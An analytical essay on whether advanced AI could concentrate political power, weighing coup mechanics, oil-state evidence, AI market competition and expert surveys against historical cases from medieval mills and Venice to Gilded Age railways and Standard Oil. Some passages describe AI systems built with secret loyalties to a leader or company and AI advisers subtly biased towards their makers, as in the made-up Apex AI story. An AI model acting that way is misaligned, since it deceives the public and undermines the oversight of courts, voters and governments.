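80,000 Hours notes that a successful coup may need only a few battalions if they can persuade the rest of the army not to intervene. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. If the army were automated, a coup's success would depend on who commanded it rather than on what thousands of soldiers believed about one another.

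Officials can refuse more quietly, by delaying, leaking, asking for the order in writing or resigning. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. Nixon needed only one willing official to dismiss the prosecutor, but taxing millions of people or watching them all takes many thousands. AI agents could do most of that work.

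Developers could, however, train military and government systems to refuse unlawful orders, and such systems might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. Automation would then replace the separate decisions of thousands of soldiers and clerks with a few decisions about how to train the systems and who commands them. Whether that is safer depends on who makes those decisions and who can check them.

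### What oil states show

Several governments get most of their revenue from oil and can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Because no government yet relies on AI for revenue in this way, these oil states are the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East, even after he allowed for other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments kept taxes low and spending high, which dampened demands for a say in government; they built up their security forces; and fewer of their citizens moved into the industrial and service jobs in which people tend to organise.

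Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over much longer periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found that it generally did not, and many of their tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

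Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and argued that the harm began only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. Once governments nationalised the industry, the money went directly to rulers. If this is right, the harm depends largely on who receives the income. AI profits currently go to private companies, so the comparison with oil would fit best if a state took over its AI industry or came to get most of its revenue from taxing it.

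Existing institutions seem to matter too. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, when it discovered oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, looks more like Norway in this respect than like a new petrostate.

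Results vary widely among dictatorships. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that period. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers who faced a serious one, as Oman's did, built a welfare state.

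This fits the bargaining theory well, including its distinction between payments and votes, since the Sultan of Oman paid for clinics but kept power for himself. Drago and Laine doubt that even such spending would survive automation, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt.

Oil states have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, even when they hardly needed taxpayers. Their history can therefore show what happens when a government stops depending on its people for money, but not what happens when it stops depending on them for force and administration, which no state has ever done. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which gives its owners some reason to invest in people, while AI gives its owners no such reason.

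### Three routes to concentrated power

Even if ordinary people lose their leverage, someone would still have to gain control. Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three ways a group could do this: by seizing existing institutions, outgrowing them economically, or distorting what everyone else knows. The experts she consulted disagreed about which matters most.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how people could use AI to seize power. They attribute the near absence of coups in mature democracies largely to the number of people who must cooperate in one, and they identify three conditions under which AI could remove this protection. Officials could deploy AI systems loyal to a particular leader rather than to the law. Someone could build in a secret loyalty, which later systems might inherit. Or a few people could have sole access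 to far more capable systems than anyone else's. The last condition already exists in a mild form, since the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

The danger depends on who holds the position. A head of government would benefit most directly from AI systems that are openly loyal to them, while a company's leaders would be better placed to hide a model's loyalty to them or reserve the best models for themselves. Only the company route starts from wealth, so only it leads to plutocracy in the ordinary sense. Even a successful coup would give the group control of only one country, and no single government makes all of the world's important decisions.

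A company or country could also become so rich that nobody else's decisions mattered much. No company now earns as much as 1 percent of world output. Suppose one reached 1 percent and then doubled in size every year, while the rest of the world grew 5 percent a year. It would match everyone else combined after about 7 years and have 99 percent of the total after about 14. If it grew 20 percent a year instead, reaching those shares would take about 34 and 69 years.

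For the arithmetic to hold, the company would have to stay ahead for the whole period. It would need to buy land, energy and minerals from people who could see what was happening, and its own government could tax it, regulate it or take it over. Hadshar accepts that such complications make the outcome less likely. She also mentions that whoever leads in AI might claim resources in space first, though nobody knows whether those claims could be defended.

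The last route weakens people's ability to notice and object. Companies and officials may keep their systems secret. Change may come too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may also rely on AI advisers that are slightly biased towards the companies that made them, perhaps because nobody checked them. Deliberate persuasion could add to these problems. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough on its own.

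She combines all three in a made-up story about a company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research. The US government, fearing China, places the industry under a nine-member council on which Apex holds three seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the country's AI computing power, but the proposal fails because the council's economic models, which Apex's systems produced, predict that blocking the merger would be disastrous. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers defend it. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

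The merger is the most plausible part of the story because it resembles ordinary lobbying. Apex keeps a question from being decided, and nobody breaks a law or cancels an election.

### Votes, rivals and fast followers

The bargaining example treats "the elite" as a single actor, but real elites quarrel. Most members of the elite would lose out if one small group took control, so they have good reason to resist, and they can use lawyers, newspapers and legislatures to do so. Factions have also often looked for allies among the public, because the public was useful to them as voters, workers or soldiers. If machines decided who won, a losing faction would gain little by recruiting ordinary people. Divisions within the elite therefore protect the public best while elections and courts still work.

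Elections and courts don't stop working when wages fall. A person with no income still has one vote, and a judge can still rule against a company that pays most of the country's taxes. In the example, a coup also remains difficult as long as officials and soldiers obey the courts. Hadshar worries that very rapid change could make elections too infrequent to matter and that lobbying could distort them. These problems could make voting less effective, and they apply to some degree without AI, but they don't show that voting depends on people having work.

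Rivals may also catch up. The fear that they won't rests partly on the idea that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, finds that AI has features of such a market. Training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, just as laying railway track costs far more than carrying one more passenger. Users also generate data that could improve the model and so attract more users.

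Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training is small compared with the market. Using their rough figures, suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and that answering everybody's questions costs $5 billion. One company serving everyone would spend $6 billion, and two companies sharing the market would spend $7 billion between them. One supplier is still cheaper, so the textbook definition still applies. But OpenAI alone expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, which leaves room for a second firm. (The leading companies were losing money anyway, mainly, in Goldstein and Salib's view, because they were spending so much on research and growth.)

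Imitating a leading AI model is also much cheaper than developing one. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a considerably better model for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years. Performance rises slowly with computing power, so a rival with much less computing power can come fairly close. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose tracks cost half as much to lay every eight months. The first company could not keep competitors out for long.

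They think user data matters less than it did. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt problems with checkable answers. This depends more on having good practice problems than on having customers.

So far the market has behaved much as Goldstein and Salib predict. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are some months behind the leaders. But their essay is about prices and quality, and that delay could matter far more in a struggle for power than it does to customers. If AI systems come to do most AI research, six months might be long enough for a leader to pull away. The essay also sets aside chips and cloud computing, which every follower needs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra see a danger in companies that control several stages of AI production at once, and warn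 that market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power.

Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a future in which AI companies are "immensely powerful" even though they have no monopoly, earn thin margins and even reduce wealth inequality. Competition would protect customers and limit fortunes, but it would not by itself give the public a say in what the companies did.

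### What scenarios can establish

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible and what would have to happen first, but not that the outcome is likely. The Apex story, for instance, depends on a company gaining a large lead in AI research, a government relying on that company's systems, and nobody finding the bias in them. People can watch for or prevent each of these. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. One weak step doesn't refute the general worry, though, because there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

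*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of work on gradual disempowerment, observes that these accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed many human helpers, most of the arguments that rulers will no longer need soldiers and officials would fail.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They gave "power centralization" a severity score of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest risks, which scored 3.49. They estimated an 18 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies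 carried on as usual, with an uncertainty range of about 12 to 25 percent, and an 11 percent chance with sensible, affordable precautions. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization, and only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often.

The experts were rating any concentration of power and resources through AI that increased inequality, so the 18 percent is not the probability of a plutocracy. "Catastrophe" could mean global authoritarian rule, more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, and a few large companies could cause losses on that scale without governing anyone.

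The panel probably leaned towards pessimism as well. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and each expert rated the severity only of risks in fields they knew. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They also explain why this risk persists partly by using the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* that power is widely shared because institutions need people. The survey is therefore better evidence that many specialists find the argument convincing than that it is true. The experts disagreed more about power centralization than about familiar dangers such as cybercrime, because they had no record of past cases to help them estimate how often it happens.

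## History before mass democracy: mills, Venetian trade and textile machines

No ruler has ever needed nobody, but small groups have many times controlled an innovation that other people depended on. Three of the best-documented cases are the watermills of medieval England, a partnership contract in Venice, and the spinning and weaving machines of industrial Britain.

### Watermills

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call the mill perhaps the defining technology of the Middle Ages. Their chapter *Cultivating Misery* reports that England had about 6,000 water-powered mills at the end of the eleventh century, or one for every 350 people. The number of waterwheels doubled over the next 200 years. Even a small mill, run by five to ten people, could replace 30 to 60 people grinding by hand.

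The French historian Marc Bloch held that the watermill was an ancient invention that spread widely only in the Middle Ages, though *The Myth of Mills* (2025) reports newer research that traces its spread back to antiquity. Bloch also described who controlled the mills. Lords could afford to build them, and many then forced their tenants to use them for a fee and confiscated the hand mills that families kept at home. According to *Hand-Mills to Wind Turbines*, serfs in some places paid a thirteenth of their grain and free men a twenty-fourth. If the lord's officers caught a man more than once on his way to a rival mill, he could lose his horse as well as his flour.

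Lords could enforce this because they also ran the courts. In 1191 a clergyman called Herbert the Dean built a windmill near the rich abbey of Bury St Edmunds. He said the wind was free to everyone and he would grind only his own grain. The abbot ordered him to pull the mill down. A church court would have decided any dispute, so Herbert gave in just before the bailiffs arrived.

At St Albans, a dispute over mills grew into a demand for self-government. The abbey had spent £100 improving its mills and insisted that tenants bring all their grain and cloth there. Victoria County History's *The city of St Albans* (1908) recounts how the townspeople refused in 1274 and lost before the king's judges, then lost again over hand mills some 40 years later. In 1326 they demanded to be free burgesses with representatives in Parliament, and they besieged the abbey. Under pressure from the crown, the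 monks granted them their own court and two members of Parliament, but the agreement did not settle the dispute over the mills.

The next abbot set out to reverse it. Before a trial in 1331, he stocked up on plenty of wine and food for the judges, who convicted the townspeople of conspiracy. The town had to surrender its deed of liberties, its seal and its common chest. It could grind its own barley only if it paid the abbey £48 a year. Acemoglu and Johnson write that the abbot paved a courtyard with confiscated millstones, which rebels broke up during the Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

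The abbots already had land, courts and the king's support, which let them monopolise the mill, then a new machine. Their power did not come from owning mills, whereas the claim about AI is that owning the machines leads to political power.

The Black Death did more than any revolt to weaken English lords. It killed between a third and a half of the population, and the survivors could demand higher wages or move to another manor. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351 and failed. The St Albans monks controlled the town until Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, and a royal charter gave the town self-government in 1553. Other milling monopolies lasted longer. *Bans and Monopolies* (2010) mentions tenants in Brittany who still had to use their lord's mill in the eighteenth century.

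Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that mills helped to make peasants poorer, because lords used the new machines to squeeze more work and fees out of them. This is harder to establish. England's population more than doubled between 1100 and 1300, and with more people on the land, living standards might have fallen anyway. They reply that in eastern Europe, where lords stayed strong, the plague brought no similar rise in wages. That is good evidence that the power of lords affected wages, but it doesn't show that mills in particular made peasants poorer. A fee of one thirteenth took 8 percent of a family's grain, but the mill also saved the family a great deal of grinding.

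Enforcement was also patchy. UK Flour Millers' *Milling through the ages* describes excavations at Wharram Percy, a Yorkshire village where archaeologists found pieces of hand millstones in many places, even though the villagers were supposed to use two manorial mills. The historian Richard Holt thinks many English peasants used the lord's mill by choice. Elsewhere, people bargained over the terms. In one twelfth-century town in Hainaut, in the southern Low Countries, anyone who had waited a day and a night at the count's mill could take their grain somewhere else.

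### Venice's Great Council

Venice comes closer to the claim about AI, because wealth there led to political power. Puga and Trefler (2014) trace this change in *International Trade and Institutional Change*. Until 1032, a few families largely kept the office of doge, the city's ruler, among their relatives. Merchants who had grown rich by trading with Constantinople then made the doges respect elections. In 1172 they set up a parliament, the Great Council.

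A trading voyage could more than double the money invested in it, but few people had enough to invest. They couldn't easily borrow either, because the lender's collateral would leave with the ship. Venetians solved this with a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor at home put up the capital, and a travelling merchant did the trading. The investor usually took three quarters of any profit and bore any loss, up to the amount invested.

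In August 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, whose grandfather had been a slave, took 300 pounds of another man's money to Constantinople. If he doubled it, the investor would gain 225 pounds and he would gain 75 without risking any of his own money. By 1207 Stagnario was financing other people's voyages and was a councillor to Venice's governor in Constantinople.

Puga and Trefler measured how common such rises were by sorting 8,178 names from the council's membership lists for 1261 to 1296 into families. At the start, 21 families held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 50 families with no seats in the early lists held 13 percent of the seats, and 47 of the original 162 families had dropped out. The Falier family, which had already produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

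The established families responded by closing the council. Four attempts failed, but on 28 February 1297 they won a vote that changed the rules. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years needed only 12 votes from a smaller body of 40, which older families controlled, to keep a seat. The rules for outsiders were much stricter. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had.

In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 companions forced their way into the council chamber, and the authorities executed them that night. An armed rising in 1310 failed partly because a storm cut communications between the rebels. Some historians attribute these revolts to personal grudges or clan feuds rather than to the closure. The council then created a secret security body, the Council of Ten, which soon had its own police. The main council also gave seats to many likely opponents to win them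 over. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in the mid-1290s.

Puga and Trefler use a simple model to explain why a council that was shutting out newcomers more than doubled in size. Suppose each council member can match three outsiders in a fight.

- At first the rich, who sit on the council, are 10 percent of the population and the middle group hoping to join them is 40 percent. If the rich close the council, the middle group revolts and wins, 40 to 30.
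- Trade makes more people rich, until the rich are 15 percent and the middle group is 35 percent. The rich now win, 45 to 35, so they can close the council. The poor stay out of the fight because they had little prospect of a seat.
- The rich would also like to bar everyone else from investing in trade. This hurts the poor too, so the 15 percent would face the other 85 percent and lose, 85 to 45.
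- If they first admit enough newcomers to make up 25 percent of the population, the sides are level at 75 to 75, and a revolt no longer succeeds.

Restrictions on trade followed. In the 1320s the state took over the galleys, the fast ships that carried silk, spices and bullion, and let only nobles bid to operate them. A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners, meaning people with no relatives on the council, took part in 51 percent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 percent from 1310 to 1323, and only one of 34 after that.

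The last drop is less dramatic than it looks, because all 34 of those contracts come from a single notary, the priest Felice de Merlis, and commoners had appeared in only 7 of the 44 he drew up before 1324. If his eight contracts with commoners were spread at random among the 78, there would be about a 6 percent chance of finding at most one in the later period. The contracts are therefore suggestive but not conclusive, though the rule that only nobles could operate galleys is not in doubt.

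Ownership then narrowed even among the nobles. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families held 38 percent of all galley shares. In 1506 one merchant told his son to agree with the other galley operators to push the price of wool down in Valencia and up in Venice.

Venice let anyone sign a colleganza but allowed only nobles to bid for galleys. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) think that this difference, between rules that apply to everybody and privileges for particular groups, explains economic growth more precisely than the usual contrast between "inclusive" and "extractive" institutions. Venice moved from general rules towards privileges. The colleganza had spread wealth for two centuries, and the families who had already profited from it stopped others from rising the same way only when newcomers began to take their seats on the council. The hereditary council lasted until the republic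 fell in 1797.

### Textile machines and the vote

British manufacturers owned new machines before they had much political power. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, but Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. Landowners dominated Parliament, and they generally sided with employers against workers. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from joining together to seek higher pay. In 1812, after textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. It lifted the ban on unions in 1824 but restored some restrictions a year later.

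The economist David Ricardo, who sat in Parliament, had believed that machines would benefit workers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) recounts that he changed his mind after seeing what power looms had done to the cotton industry. In 1821 he wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work that workers did.

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) provides the best-known figures on who gained. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent while real wages rose only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth.

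Allen explains both periods without mentioning unions or votes. New technology made capital more valuable while capital was still scarce, so profits rose. Owners invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. Full automation might remove this self-correction.

The size of the gap is in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer output data and lists rival wage estimates. The 12 percent figure comes from Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own price index would raise it to 18 percent. Gregory Clark, and separately Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, found much larger increases, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their estimates.

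| Growth in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46 |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38 |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12 |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18 |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5 |

Crafts's main objection is that Allen used the wrong prices to work out labour's share of income. Suppose a mill worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. The worker spends most of the money on bread, so is only slightly better off. But the employer must now sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage, so the worker's continued poverty doesn't show that labour's share of the income from cloth has fallen. Foreigners who buy the cheaper cloth get part of the benefit. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840.

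With this correction, labour's share rises slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Profits still grew, from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of land rents. If Crafts is right, the new rich took their larger share from the old rich, who controlled Parliament. British workers waited a long time for their lives to improve much, but Britain would then be a poor example of machine owners taking income from labour.

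The manufacturers' wealth brought them political power. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to industrial towns and votes to many middle-class men. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs on grain that had protected landowners' income and raised the price of factory workers' food. But neither landowners nor manufacturers kept political power to themselves. A second Reform Act in 1867 gave the vote to many male workers in towns, and a third in 1884 extended it to many in the countryside. About 60 percent of men could then vote, while women had to wait until 1918.

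In Acemoglu and Robinson's bargaining theory, these reforms were concessions to the threat of unrest. Party rivalry also mattered. A Conservative government passed the 1867 act partly to outdo the Liberals. The demand for labour improved workers' lives before elections gave them much say. Allen dates the rise in wages to around 1840, when hardly any factory workers could vote, so votes cannot have started it.

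### Innovations that elites lost or blocked

Printing weakened the Catholic Church, one of the most powerful elites in Europe, which had great influence over which books scribes copied and what those books taught. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first printed books in the 1450s, more than 200 towns had presses. When Martin Luther attacked the Church in 1517, printers sold his pamphlets faster than the authorities could suppress them. The Reformation that followed helped Henry VIII break with Rome and seize the monasteries, including St Albans. Rulers tried to control the press. The English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly of printing in 1557, and licensing lapsed only in 1695.

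Other rulers kept new technology out because they expected to lose by it. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Austrian emperor Francis I resisted railways because he feared they would bring revolution. Russia's finance minister, Egor Kankrin, also opposed them, and an 1849 law restricted new factories in Moscow. Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War, when its backwardness had also become dangerous.

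Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a very secure elite allows innovation because it expects to stay in power. An elite facing strong competition also allows it, because rivals might replace a ruler who holds the country back. Elites in between are the most likely to block it. On this view, British landowners could tolerate factories because they expected to keep much of their position, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary had more to fear. The theory is hard to test because historians must judge how secure an elite felt, and they may be tempted to infer this from what the elite did. But the cases show that rulers don't always see a powerful new technology as a way to strengthen their rule.

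Historians such as Joel Mokyr emphasise how widely the gains from technology spread in the long run. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), which Mokyr co-wrote, traces the use of English watermills from grinding grain to cloth-making, tin smelting, mining and ironworking. As their use grew, so did the number of wrights, the skilled craftsmen who built the machinery. Mills that enriched medieval lords thus also helped create skills that Britain could use when it industrialised.

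This is a strong argument against the view that machines must leave most people poor. It is less reassuring about power and about how long the gains can take to arrive. A serf who resented the lord's mill in 1200 lived more than six centuries before the rapid wage growth Allen describes. Venice shows that a city can be prosperous while a few families keep everybody else out of government.

### What three chosen cases can show

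The mills, the colleganza and the textile machines are famous partly because the people who controlled them became rich or powerful. If elites had captured only ten of 100 major innovations before 1900, someone who chose three of those ten would still find capture every time, just as if elites had captured all 100. The three cases can therefore show that capture is possible and how it worked, but not how often it happens.

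Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to identify causes. For example, medieval lords had their own courts, and it seems obvious that these helped them monopolise mills. To know how much the courts mattered, we would need to look at places where lords had courts but no monopoly, and places where they had a monopoly but no courts. The records from St Albans don't allow that comparison.

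*Mills, Cranes and the Great Divergence* (Economic and Social History Blog, 2017) summarises research by Bas van Bavel, Eltjo Buringh and Jessica Dijkman, who found that the use of mills and cranes grew in medieval western Europe but declined in the Middle East. They tested several explanations for the difference and rejected most of them. Rosenberg (2022) finds that places prominent in medieval trade tended to fall behind in nineteenth-century industry, and links inclusive *local* institutions to conditions that held industry back. If Rosenberg is right, sharing power more widely does not guarantee that a town will welcome new machines.

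A fairer test would choose innovations without regard to who gained from them, then count how many a small group captured and for how long. It would also have to include countries where many ordinary people could already vote, such as the United States, where most white men could vote when the railway and oil fortunes grew.

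## History under elections: railways, the telegraph and oil in the United States

The United States held regular elections throughout the late nineteenth century. Black men gained the right to vote, on paper, in 1870, and women gained it nationwide in 1920. The owners of the railways, telegraph lines and oil refineries had to work through legislators because they could not close the legislature to outsiders, as the Venetian nobles had.

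### Railways

Railways needed land, credit and permission to build from the government from the start. According to Klein's *How the Gilded Age's Top 1 Percent Thrived on Corruption* (2020), the federal government gave them more than 150 million acres, an area larger than France. Congress also lent government bonds to the Union Pacific, which was building west from Omaha, and let the company borrow more by mortgaging the track.

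The Union Pacific's main shareholders also owned a construction company called Crédit Mobilier, so they could hire themselves and set the price. In August 1867 Oakes Ames, a congressman from Massachusetts who had invested in both companies, signed a contract to build 667 miles of track for $47 million, and Crédit Mobilier's shareholders took the profit. A Stanford University history site lists estimates of what they made ranging from $11.9 million to $42.8 million, depending on how one values the railway shares and bonds that Crédit Mobilier received as payment.

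That December Ames began offering Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress at face value, when insiders thought them worth at least twice as much. Some members paid nothing. *Credit Mobilier Investigation*, an 1873 U.S. House committee report, found that James Garfield, a future president, agreed to take ten shares, for which he owed $1,047 with interest. By June 1868 their dividends had brought in $1,376. Ames kept what Garfield owed and gave him a cheque for the remaining $329.

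Ames assured members who worried about a conflict of interest that the railway wanted nothing more from Congress, and the committee believed him. He wanted to stop new laws, especially a bill to regulate the railway's rates. He explained that men need little urging to look after their own property. The committee could not find that the shares had changed what any of these members did in office, but it remarked that a member's private appeals to colleagues often count for more than a vote.

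The scheme came to light because two investors fell out. Henry McComb sued, claiming that Crédit Mobilier owed him 250 shares, and the New York *Sun* published letters from the lawsuit in September 1872. The House censured Ames and James Brooks, a Democrat who had put 150 shares in his son-in-law's name while serving as a government director of the railway. In 1874 the Democrats gained almost 100 seats and took control of the House. The journalist Robert Mitchell (2026), in *The Ultimate Congressional Scandal*, thinks the scandal helped them, although Congress had also voted itself a pay rise just before a financial panic. Voters still elected Garfield president in 1880.

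State regulators were easier to win over. In 1880 California set up an elected three-member commission to control railway rates. One member, Beerstecher, had little money when he took office and left at least $12,000 richer, the equivalent of three years' salary. Another, Cone, bought a ranch and sold it five months later to the treasurer of the Southern Pacific railway at a profit of $100,000. In two years and seven months the commission achieved only some cuts in the rates for farm products. Daggett (1922), in *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific*, finds the evidence of bribery circumstantial but convincing.

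Collis Huntington, one of the railway's owners, managed its political interests in Washington. In letters to a partner in the 1870s, he discussed paying one man a fixed $10,000 to $20,000 a year if the man would control his friends there. According to notes by the historian Richard White, the sergeant-at-arms of the House was working for Huntington's Central Pacific. The company's general and legal expenses averaged more than $500,000 a year between 1875 and 1885, and its executives never properly explained them. Klein calls this money thinly disguised bribes. Daggett is more careful, and much of it probably did pay for lawyers and ordinary lobbying.

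Huntington often lost. In 1878 Congress passed the Thurman Act, which made the Pacific railways set money aside to repay their government loans, and he called that Congress the worst ever assembled. He also had to spend money fighting Tom Scott, a rival who wanted a subsidy for a southern line. In the lecture *Corporations, Corruption, and the Modern Lobby*, White (2009) argued that corporations took over the political process to compete with each other. Their efforts could therefore cancel out when they wanted opposite things. On a question such as rate regulation, where railways wanted the same thing, their rivalry did not help the farmers who paid the rates.

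### The telegraph and the election of 1876

By 1866 Western Union controlled more than 90 percent of the American telegraph business. It worked closely with the Associated Press, which supplied news by telegraph to papers across the country. Blondheim points out in *Rehearsal for media regulation* that few Americans sent telegrams, but practically everyone who could read a newspaper read Associated Press reports. Congress responded by passing the Telegraph Act of 1866, which helped new companies build lines and gave the government an option to buy the existing ones. Wolff considers the act, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, a bold measure against a monopoly of unprecedented size, even though it had little effect.

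The presidential election of 1876 gave the two companies their best opportunity to use their position. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote by about 250,000, but both parties claimed Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. Congress appointed a commission of 15, which split 8 to 7 along party lines and gave the presidency to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, by one electoral vote.

The Associated Press's bias towards Hayes is well documented. Tim Wu writes in *The Master Switch* (excerpted on the blog Dialogic, 2013) that the agency's chief political operator, William Henry Smith, was a close friend of Hayes. Blevins, in *News Over the Wires*, summarises Blondheim's finding that the agency covered the election with extreme bias while trying to appear objective.

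The more serious allegation is that Western Union spied for Hayes. Lasar (2011) writes that the company secretly gave Smith the telegrams of leading Democrats during the dispute, and that Smith passed what he learned to the Hayes camp. According to the History News Network, Wu also says that Western Union leaked to the *New York Times* a telegram that encouraged Republicans to fight on. Both are modern retellings, and Lasar gets Smith's name wrong. The historian Ari Hoogenboom's account of election night is less sinister. In his telling, the fiercely Republican managing editor of the *Times* was encouraged by hopeful reports from the disputed states and signs that the Democrats were unsure of victory.

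House Democrats had a strong motive to prove a conspiracy when they investigated in 1878, but they found nothing substantial against Hayes, as American Heritage recounts. Telegrams from Western Union's files that reached the press showed instead that Democrats had tried to bribe the vote-counting boards. So the spying remains an allegation, and nobody has shown that either company changed the result. Such spying was certainly possible, though, and customers had no way to check for it. White's notes mention that the Union Pacific suspected Western Union's New York offices of monitoring the railway's telegrams.

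Voters never broke this monopoly. Campaigns to put the telegraph under the Post Office failed, and ETHW's *Western Union* describes the telephone as the far more serious threat. Alexander Graham Bell had tried to sell his patent to Western Union, and in 1909 the telephone company that grew out of his invention bought control of Western Union.

### Oil and the election of 1896

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined crude oil into kerosene for lamps. Refiners bought much the same crude and made much the same product, so the price of transport could decide which of them survived. In 1872 Rockefeller joined other refiners and three railways in a secret plan called the South Improvement Company. The public rate for carrying a barrel of crude to Cleveland would be 80 cents. Members would get a rebate of 40 cents on each barrel they shipped, and a "drawback" of 40 cents on each barrel an outsider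 shipped, taken from what the outsider paid. If a member and an outsider each shipped one barrel, the outsider would pay 80 cents and the member would in effect pay nothing.

The plan leaked, oil producers refused to sell to the members, and Pennsylvania revoked the company's charter within weeks. By then Rockefeller had bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland. Standard Oil kept negotiating secret rebates, and by about 1880 it refined roughly 90 percent of the country's oil. Its defenders point out that a railway saves money when a customer guarantees full trains every day, and that the price of kerosene fell by more than half. Those are fair arguments for a bulk discount, but not for collecting a payment on a competitor's freight.

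Standard Oil also paid politicians. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst read out letters showing that the Standard Oil executive John Archbold had sent tens of thousands of dollars to Joseph Foraker, a serving senator from Ohio. Foraker said the money was for legal work unconnected with Congress, but the letters ended his career.

All of this was what White calls "retail corruption", in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The New Gilded Age* (2015). Before the 1890s, companies mostly bought the favour of people already in office, because elections were much harder to influence. State legislatures chose US senators, so a company that wanted a friendly senator needed to persuade only a few hundred people.

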